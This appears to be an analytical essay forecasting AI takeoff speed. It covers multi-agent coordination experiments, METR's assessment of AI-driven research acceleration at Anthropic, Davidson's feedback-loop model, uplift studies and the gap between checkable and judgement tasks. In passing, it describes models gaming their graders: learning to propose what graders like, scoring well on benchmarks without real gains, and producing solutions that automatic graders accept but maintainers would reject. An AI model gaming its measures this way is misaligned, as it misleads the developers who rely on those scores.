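Current models can also do badly in groups. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of 4 to 16 researchers an agent and had the agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The Claude Opus 5 agents could message one another, but they completed work worth 30% of the best possible total. A single coordinator serving everyone reached 64%. The coordinator saw every request in one place, while each agent in the group worked for a different person, so this was not a pure equal-compute test.

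Identical agents that share all their information can also do worse as a group because they all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents had nine jobs to place with two services, one with room for six and the other with room for two. In all 24 runs in which a group of agents saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger service, so the group completed six jobs when eight were possible. One proposed remedy is to give each agent a private random number and send those with a number below 0.22 to the smaller service, which would then receive about two of the nine jobs.

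Some of these failures are easy to fix. When Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader who ranked jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people beat the coordinator. They also tested teams of agents that booked urgent appointments at a clinic. Adding three instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The instructions mainly told the agents to book a same-day visit and finish the booking before ending the call. A coordinator without those instructions reached 84.3%.

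This is the best support here for the social view, because better organisation made a large difference with the same models. It also means that existing models can have a capability overhang as a group, which someone could eliminate in an afternoon by writing better instructions. But people wrote these instructions. In the more ambitious versions of the theory, agents would have to develop better institutions from their own interactions, which these agents did not do.

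### What large teams have achieved since

Agents have since done much more impressive work together than anything on Moltbook. Paliskara and colleagues note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof that, in a version of the problem with an outside force, the solution can break down in finite time. Another of their examples is a large AI run that moved Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

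Better models probably explain most of the increase in problem difficulty. Project Sid had already connected up to about 1,000 agents in 2024, and Moltbook connected far more in January 2026, without comparable results. That comparison is imperfect because nobody had organised either group to do mathematics. But Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that performance rose with the model's general ability in all five of their designs, including the one with a single agent. Organisation may still have been essential, especially for dividing up the work and checking the parts.

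An investigator could separate the effect of the model from that of the organisation by varying each independently, as with models and settings. One test would give a single copy of the newer model the team's whole budget, and another would put copies of an older model in the newer team structure. If the single copy succeeded, the team was unnecessary for the result itself. If it failed and the team of older models succeeded, the organisation would explain most of the success.

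A team that only ties with a single agent in these tests can still matter for takeoff, because it may finish much sooner. Suppose a project takes one agent 1,000 days and can be split into 1,000 equal, independent parts. A thousand agents could finish it in one day using the same total computation, ignoring the work of combining the parts. If a tenth of the project has to be done in sequence, they need about 101 days. Adding a million more agents would then save less than a day, while a model that did the sequential part twice as fast would save 50 days.

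## Asking whether the ability speeds up AI research

The fifth check is whether the ability speeds up AI research, which even a narrow ability can do. Saving time matters most when the project is building the next AI model, because each new model is then better at helping to build the one after it.

### Why a narrow ability could be enough

A chess engine can beat every human, but its skill at chess doesn't help it design a better chess engine. AI research is different because its product is AI. A system that was superb at AI research but mediocre at law, medicine and small talk could still design a better successor, and the successor could do the same. Later systems could add the missing skills once they were good enough to work out how. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin while AI was still weak in most fields.

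An AI that replaced AI researchers would need a fairly wide range of skills, because researchers write code, run experiments, make sense of confusing results and decide what to try next. It couldn't be as narrow as a chess engine, but it wouldn't need to be able to settle a dispute or keep a congregation together.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, allows for this by forecasting two milestones separately. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the first, *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November 2026 the forecasters all thought SAR was likely to arrive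 during 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Running a lasting religion would count towards TED-AI but not towards SAR. Getting from SAR to TED-AI means going from excellence at research to excellence at nearly everything. That might take weeks if SAR found much better general learning methods, or years if other fields required data that only hospitals, courts and factories could supply.

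AI can also speed up research long before it can replace the researchers. To find out whether it is already speeding up AI research, we need a way to measure how fast AI is improving.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark is useful for long. Early models score near zero on a hard test, and later ones score near 100% on an easy test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, much as exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability, *A*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*. The predicted score is

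score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. A fitting procedure adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The procedure can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they took.

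Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 110 and a hard one has a difficulty of 150, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with an ability of 150 scores 98% and 50%. The 20-point gain in ability adds 10 percentage points to the easy benchmark score and 38 to the hard one, so the hard benchmark separates these models more clearly.

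The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius, so a score twice as high doesn't mean a model is twice as able. But we can say that scores rose twice as fast in one year as in another, because changing the zero or the unit doesn't affect that ratio. The ratio can change if a different formula stretches only part of the scale. If the formula put the strongest models further apart and the weaker ones closer together, recent progress would look faster even though the test results were the same.

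### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from 12 August. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment and did not try out the unreleased models itself.

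Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, which also covers unreleased models. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

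The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which can stretch part of the scale as described above. The estimates then ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, with the best models already scoring close to the maximum, where a large gain in ability barely changes the score.

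When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If we apply that share to the 1.9 estimate, AI is responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure.

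The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9-fold figure. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI had not yet made major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

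Outsiders can't check the guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions covered METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details on bottlenecks, which a takeoff forecaster would want to see. Brinsa gives an example of how much private evidence can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

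### Other explanations for the acceleration

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). The best ECI scores across the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. On this account, Anthropic's speed-up may have been the same gain from reasoning training, arriving later.

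This could also help explain the lower figure for all developers, since their earlier record would already include OpenAI's speed-up. METR agrees that other factors mattered in late 2025, so the disagreement is over what has kept progress fast since then. One argument for AI's role is that the easiest improvements run out, so a faster pace should be hard to sustain without more research labour. However, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress stayed roughly steady after its own speed-up, which began when coding agents were too weak to have caused it.

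Part of the change could also be a single jump. Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is a model family above Opus, previously its largest. If Mythos had raised scores once and progress had then returned to its old rate, a line drawn through the jump would exaggerate future progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could support this explanation, but that the unreleased models rule it out. Including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

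dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a mixture, with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well. That would still be a substantial acceleration, but it would lower any forecast that extends the 1.9 trend.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace at which models improve, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

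Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better algorithms. Growth in compute did not speed up, so better algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. If each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, then doubling the total from two units to four requires algorithms to contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms originally supplied two-thirds of the progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

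Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute follows its usual trend, research output rises with the square root of labour. Getting two to three times the output then takes four to nine times the labour. Keeping up the faster pace takes more labour each month, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Cotra roughly estimates that it would take ten times the labour today.

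That is a much bigger change than giving every researcher nine assistants, because assistants need instructions and get in one another's way. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar standard, called *serial labor acceleration*. A company has a fourfold acceleration if it would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have its technical staff do everything four times faster, including thinking and attending meetings. The post called a fourfold acceleration very unlikely at the time.

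In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, which is close to Cotra's figure. The agreement is weak evidence, because Cotra's estimate could easily have been five or 20 under other reasonable assumptions, and the staff figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. Staff may also have based their answers on the part of their job that AI has changed most. Someone who codes ten times faster but spends half the day in meetings is only about 1.8 times faster overall. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

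### Davidson's loop

Even a tenfold increase in research labour does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, which requires each gain to lead to a larger one. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the process into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The question is whether this loop can keep accelerating without more compute.

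We can measure how strongly each stage responds by the percentage rise in its output for a 1% rise in its input. Capability therefore has to be on a scale where percentages are meaningful, such as the training compute that would have produced the same improvement. ECI points don't work because their zero is arbitrary. The number for the last stage also has to account for ideas becoming harder to find. Progress accelerates if the product of the three numbers is greater than one.

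The numbers in this table are invented, but the last column gives Davidson's actual views after METR's assessment:

| Stage | Response | Response with a compute bottleneck | Davidson's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to research labour | 1.5 | 1.5 | Much stronger than he had thought |
| Labour to total research effort | 0.6 | 0.4 | Stronger, but bottlenecks are still plausible |
| Effort to capability | 1.3 | 1.3 | A little stronger |
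| Whole loop | 1.17 | 0.78 | Could still go either way |

In the first case, a 1% gain in capability leads to further gains of 1.17%, then 1.37%, then 1.60%, and progress keeps speeding up. With the bottleneck, the further gains are 0.78%, 0.61% and 0.47%, and they shrink toward zero. The second loop still matters because the later gains eventually raise the original 1% to about 4.5%. Davidson likewise expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if progress didn't keep accelerating.

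With these numbers, the process runs away if the middle response is above about 0.51 and settles down if it is below. Cotra's assumption that labour and compute matter equally would make the middle response 0.5 and the whole loop 0.975, just under the threshold of 1. A small change in the middle response, which nobody has measured well, would therefore change the outcome.

Davidson changed his mind most about the first stage, because a moderate rise in ECI seems to have brought a large rise in research labour. That inference depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration. If hiring or a new training method caused more of it than METR thinks, the increase in AI labour was smaller.

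At the second stage, Davidson thinks a doubling of the pace without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because on those views extra labour should have made little difference. But a bottleneck could still appear later. Ten times as many researchers with the same chips will spend more of their time waiting for experiments, so a response of 0.6 today could fall to 0.4 as AI labour grows. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, so finding them would require more compute. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

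Davidson also thinks the third stage looks somewhat stronger, because some of the acceleration came from progress getting easier, especially in training models by rewarding successful attempts. He adds that anyone who doubts AI's role at the first stage should raise their estimate of the third by more, because something must have made progress faster. That is true of the past year, but if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was getting a late, one-off gain from reasoning training, the next doubling of effort may not bring a similar gain.

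### What Moltbook adds to the loop

A display like Moltbook could be relevant to the first stage if it showed agents doing useful research. The closest thing on the site was the highly upvoted account of a routine coding job. But developers already knew that models could code, and they had much better ways to measure how well.

Social ability could matter more at the second stage. Thousands of AI researchers would have to share a limited number of chips, avoid repeating one another's experiments and drop failing projects quickly. If they did this as badly as the agents sharing a computing budget in Paliskara and colleagues' experiment, a lot of labour would add little to total effort. Moltbook's agents didn't have to divide scarce computing power, but if agents on a forum worked out a good way to do so, that would be interesting evidence about takeoff, even if they never mentioned AI research.

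The third stage depends on how many better algorithms remain to be found and how hard they are to find, and no amount of conversation about consciousness provides evidence about either.

The display could also matter if skill on a forum is an early sign of a wider ability that helps with research. To test this, an investigator could score many models on a private copy of the forum and on a set of research tasks, then check whether the forum scores improve predictions of the research scores beyond what ECI already provides. If they don't, a forecaster who knows a model's ECI score learns nothing more about its research ability from forum behavior such as founding a religion.

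### Uplift experiments

The best evidence for the first stage would come from randomly varying how much AI help researchers get and measuring how much they achieve. METR did this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed them down by 20%. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why a repeat of the study that began in August 2025 gave unreliable results. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused probably gained the most from it, so the study probably underestimated the speed-up. It was also hard to time developers who ran several agents at once.

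METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design that avoids the recruitment problem by giving everyone AI. In this pilot, METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

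This directly measures how a better model increases research labour on a fixed task. It compares two models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be considerably larger or smaller. It also covers only one kind of work. If speeding up scripts took a fifth of a researcher's week and nothing else changed, doing it 1.8 times as fast would save about 9% of the week. Repeating the experiment with each new model and a wider range of tasks would show whether each ECI point now adds more labour than it used to, as Lifland and colleagues believe.

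Tests of models working alone can show much larger speedups. Tom's Hardware reports on a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster by April 2026. But developers have already highly optimised the code they use for their best models, so there is far less left to gain. METR (2026) made the same point about research benchmarks in July, noting that an agent may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the algorithms that leading companies use.

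Counting output has a similar weakness. Anthropic's engineers now each merge about eight times as much code as they did before 2026, but the company's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When code takes less effort to write, people write code that wasn't worth the effort before. Thomas Kwa nevertheless calculates in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

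### Shares of research tasks automated

Another approach is to measure how much of the work AI can do by itself. Full automation has not arrived. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports an early answer of "No" based on Epoch AI's InnovationEval test, and METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. But AI can speed up research by automating much less than all of it, so the 
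share that matters is somewhere between none and all of the work.

Anthropic has published a graph of how the share of its research tasks at each level of automation has changed over time, and Lifland and colleagues extend it to forecast SAR. Naam complains that Anthropic's published data on how AI performs inside the company is less detailed than OpenAI's.

Even a precise share has to be converted into a speed-up. If AI did a share *a* of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research labour would speed up by a factor of

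1 / (1 − *a*)

If AI did half the work, research labour would double. AI would have to do 90% of the work to reach Cotra's tenfold figure. The last few percentage points make the most difference, since going from 90% to 95% would double the speed-up from tenfold to twentyfold.

The formula's estimate can be too low because it leaves out the help people get with tasks that AI can't finish alone, or too high because it leaves out the time they spend checking AI's work. A company's figure could also be too high if it covers only the tasks that staff chose to hand over, because they may keep the hardest ones for themselves.

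A list of existing tasks also leaves out work that AI makes newly worth doing. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more of them. Those extra experiments would increase the company's research effort without automating anything its staff used to do. How much they add depends on whether anyone can tell which ideas are worth trying.

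## Judging whether gains in checkable work spread to other work

The sixth check is whether AI that improves at checkable tasks also improves at judgement tasks. A *checkable task* is one whose result a computer can score quickly and automatically, such as making a program run faster. Deciding which ideas are worth trying is a *judgement task*, because the result is hard to score. A research direction may need a year to produce results, and even then experts can disagree about whether it was the best choice.

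Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed now depends on whether gains in checkable work spread to other work. Cotra recalls that ten years ago people argued mostly about whether AGI was over a century away or might be only 20 years away. Today many people expect it within a few years but still expect a slow takeoff. If gains spread, a model that becomes superhuman at code and mathematics should soon become superhuman at medicine, business and politics too. Otherwise, AI has to learn each field separately, at whatever pace that field allows.

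### Why reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A common version compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose a model tries a coding problem eight times and passes the tests twice. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Training then shifts the model towards what it did in the successes and away from what it did in the failures.

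A developer needs a huge number of these scores. If the tests take one second, one computer can score 10,000 attempts in under three hours. If scoring a research direction takes a month-long experiment, 10,000 scores take more than 800 years of experiments. The developer could run many experiments at once, at great expense. It could instead ask experts or another model to guess which directions will work, but then the model being trained learns to propose directions that the graders like. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim at it.

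Checkable tasks can be extremely hard. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) calls perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Few intellectual tasks are harder, but a computer can check a proof line by line.

The gains may not spread far even among checkable tasks. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, which AI companies had deliberately targeted. The fourth, WeirdML V2, in which models write code that learns from unusual data, is also scored automatically but showed no clear acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on that kind of setup. This evidence is weak, because the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration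 could easily go undetected.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated an earlier version of this problem on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended on a fairly small number of deep insights into learning and reasoning. He argued that an AI built on enough of them could start an intelligence explosion, and he expected a single project to pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours.

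Hanson thought of ability as a large collection of tools and pieces of knowledge, each useful for a limited range of jobs. He imagined a company called UberTool that used its own tools to build better tools. Real companies do this all the time without taking over the world, because each improvement helps only a little and companies depend on things that others make. He was also sympathetic to Cyc, a project that had been entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand since 1984, because he thought a mind's power came mostly from what it knew.

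In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game go without studying any human games. Within three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as support for his side of the takeoff debate with Hanson. Hanson replied that one game is little evidence of how many tools a general mind needs. Go is also fully checkable, since the rules determine who has won.

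Language models have provided some evidence for both of them. A few general ideas have improved many abilities at once. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, notes that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's models, to improve machine translation. The same design also worked well for predicting text of all kinds and generating images. Developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models are now useful in many other fields.

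However, these ideas only worked because developers had an enormous amount of human writing to train on, which is much closer to Hanson's picture. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data from 2019 to 2026 with network designs from the same years and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Several companies also have models of similar ability, so no single project is far ahead of the rest of the world.

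Patel doesn't think the result about data favours a slow takeoff. Most of the improvement in the data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers do that work without being experts in the subjects the text covers, so an AI doing research might do it too. Even if Hanson is right about what intelligence consists of, he could be wrong about how long it takes to collect.

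A model that does well on one test usually does well on others, but this can't settle whether gains in one skill spread to others. Developers work on many skills at once, so scores would rise together even if practice at one skill never improved another.

### METR's judgement tasks

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were still improving exponentially on checkable tasks but did worse on judgement tasks. In one judgement task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another judgement task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

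The same summary reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgement. These statements are hard to reconcile. METR may have set its bar below the quality at which staff would use an evaluation, or the harsher verdicts may not cover the newest models.

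If the comparison with a year earlier is right, models have improved noticeably at this judgement task. But we can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. The grades also don't show that training on checkable tasks caused the improvement, since developers may have trained models on evaluation design directly. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

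Evaluation design deserves more attention than philosophy in a takeoff forecast, because a good evaluation turns a judgement task into a checkable one. If models could write evaluations that experts trusted, developers could use those evaluations to extend reinforcement learning to fields where it now works badly. The philosophy result is also harder to interpret, because someone has to grade the arguments, and a model that disagrees with the grader loses marks even when the model is right.

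### OpenAI's record of real research tasks

Company records show how agents do on the work that researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that these were delegated tasks, so the figure leaves out work that researchers kept for themselves. Success also varied by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

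These figures come close to showing that AI does better at work that needs judgement than at work that is easy to check. Inference code is fairly easy to check, because it should give the right outputs and run fast. Watching a training run sounds more like judgement, since someone has to decide whether an odd-looking curve matters. The difference probably has more to do with the fact that most checks on a training run are routine, while inference code has to fit a large existing system with many unwritten requirements. Tasks can be hard for AI for reasons other than being hard to score.

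The rise from 23% to 46% lets us estimate how quickly agents are improving at real work. Suppose success falls with task length as it does in METR's formula for the time horizon, with the same illustrative slope of 0.86. For a task of length *t* with success rate *p*, the horizon is

*h* = *t* × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/0.86)

For a typical task of three hours, the horizon was about 44 minutes in March and two and a half hours in October. It doubled every four months, nearly as fast as METR's latest trend of every 3.6 months. But METR's tests give a horizon of about 40 hours, 16 times as long. At these rates, the horizon on real work would be about 15 months behind the horizon on the tests.

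Naam thinks real work is falling further behind. He calculates that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Both calculations could be right if most of the improvement came before June, or if it was greater on long tasks than on short ones. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

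A constant 15-month delay would postpone a fast takeoff but not prevent it. If real work improves at half the rate of the tests, the delay keeps growing, and impressive test results become less and less useful for predicting what AI can do elsewhere. We can't tell which is happening from seven months of data from one company.

### Reed's argument that AI has to learn in the world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in most other fields would quickly follow. He argues that models become good at what they practise, and that practice requires a supply of problems and a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. For most kinds of work, he says, AI companies have neither and can get them only by deploying models throughout the economy.

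The internet doesn't fill the gap, because most text about a job describes the work without recording how anyone did it. Code is the main exception, since a program is the finished work. Reed compares training on descriptions of other jobs to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. For example, models can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion, but training them to write good advice doesn't train them to win.

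As further evidence, Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for reinforcement learning. Mechanize describes each environment as a week of one engineer's work to fix one weakness in a leading model. If training on code improved everything, AI companies would have less reason to buy these environments. But they might buy them anyway, because a targeted fix is faster than waiting for a general improvement. Reed also admits that he may be underestimating how well reinforcement learning generalises.

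One objection is that future models will need less data. Reed answers that even an enormous improvement in learning from data is no help when the data doesn't exist. That is true before deployment, but the improvement would matter a great deal once customers start providing data. If they provide 10,000 scored attempts a day, a model that needs a million attempts will have them in 100 days, while one that needs a thousand will have them in under two and a half hours. The delay would still be long in politics or medicine, where a single election or drug trial can take years. Reed's argument therefore implies very different delays in different fields.

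Companies could also try to simulate the missing experience. Reed doubts they could tell whether a skill learned in a simulation was real. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he also argues that some facts, such as what customers will pay for a new product, don't exist until people make their choices, so nobody can put them into a simulation.

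I find this convincing for new products and elections, but less so for Reed's own board-game examples. The rules of Dominion determine who wins, so a model could practise against copies of itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, without being deployed. A lot of work, such as drafting contracts or planning factories, falls between these cases, and a simulation might be good enough to teach a model part of the job.

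Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes a similar argument to Cotra in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He says AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations. That takes time, and people may not want an AI to make its beginner's mistakes on them.

### Could an AI researcher find better ways to learn?

Patel agrees that current models are narrow. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos. Yet GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. He expects AI that is good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as there was between those two models. On this view, the AI doing the research only has to find a training method that produces a model able to learn video editing, along with everything else.

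For this to work, the AI researcher needs a quick way to tell whether a new method is better. Patel thinks AI research has many such measures. The main one for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, is its loss on text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of words and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives every correct word a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39, and at 50% the loss is 0.69. Computers can calculate this in minutes without human judgment. He also proposes measuring how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen and how many open mathematical problems it solves.

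Cindy Wu objected on X that choosing a measure is most of the work of building AGI. A developer has to turn a vague idea of ability into something a computer can score and a model can't game. Patel replied that intelligence is general, so real improvements show up on many measures at once. He cites the transformer and reasoning models as evidence.

Those are good examples, but people remember them because they spread. Researchers have published many methods that raised one score and improved nothing else. To judge Patel's reply, we would need to know what proportion of the methods that improved his proposed measures also improved unrelated work. An AI doing research could produce thousands of candidate methods, so even a small proportion might be enough if the AI could tell which ones were real improvements.

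Reed raises the same problem for methods that let a model keep learning on the job. He doubts that an isolated AI researcher could choose between two such methods without a varied set of real problems to test them on. New video games would supply some variety, but unlike running a company, they have clear rules and usually a score.

AI mastering games may not help decide between the two sides. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he already expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store in 2027, so seeing it happen should barely change his forecast. How much practice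 the AI needed would be more informative.

### Bodkin's model of research taste

Forecasters can express the disagreement as a number. The model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), built with help from Claude Fable 5.2, divides AI research into three steps. Researchers run small experiments, apply the best result to a large model, and hope the large model is more valuable in practice. *Transfer* is the share of the small-scale gain that carries over to the large model's test scores. *Validity* is how well those scores reflect real value.

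Suppose a small experiment raises a score by 10 points, half of that gain survives at full scale, and 40% of what survives is real, leaving two points of real value. Perfect transfer would raise this to four points. Further gains would then require better experiments or better validity, because predicting the large model's scores more accurately would no longer help.

Improving either transfer or validity takes research taste, a sense of which results will hold up. Researchers can check transfer fairly quickly by training the large model and looking at its scores, so AI can practise predicting it. Checking validity is a judgement task, because researchers have to notice gaming and test models in real applications.

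The model measures taste in standard deviations (SDs), a unit based on how much researchers differ from one another. If taste follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.5 SD takes an average researcher past 69% of colleagues, and a gain of 3 SD takes that researcher to about the best in 740. AI's taste for transfer improves by 3 SD for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The two scenarios differ in how fast its taste for validity improves:

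| Taste for transfer | Taste for validity | Predicted arrival of TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 SD a year | 3 SD a year | June 2027 |
| 3 SD a year | 0.5 SD a year | February 2029 |

If taste for validity improves at a sixth of the rate, TED-AI, AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task, arrives 20 months later. The delay is limited partly because research speeds up, so a year of progress at the 2025 pace takes less than a calendar year. If research runs three times as fast, taste for validity improves by 1.5 SD per calendar year even in the slower scenario. Improvement in checkable work therefore speeds up improvement in other work to some extent.

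The choice between 0.5 and 3 SD matters more than the precision of the dates. The closest thing to a measurement is METR's report that models went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it at designing evaluations. To convert this to SDs, METR would need to rate human designers on the same scale and show how much their scores vary.

A single number for validity also leaves out differences between fields. Test scores may be a good guide to real value in coding but a poor one in management. TED-AI has to beat experts in almost every field, so the fields with the lowest validity could delay it long after average validity is high. Reed would probably therefore expect a later date than February 2029.

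### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's position

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it could automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of progress towards self-improving AI use verifiable tasks, so the results may make such AI look closer than it is. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

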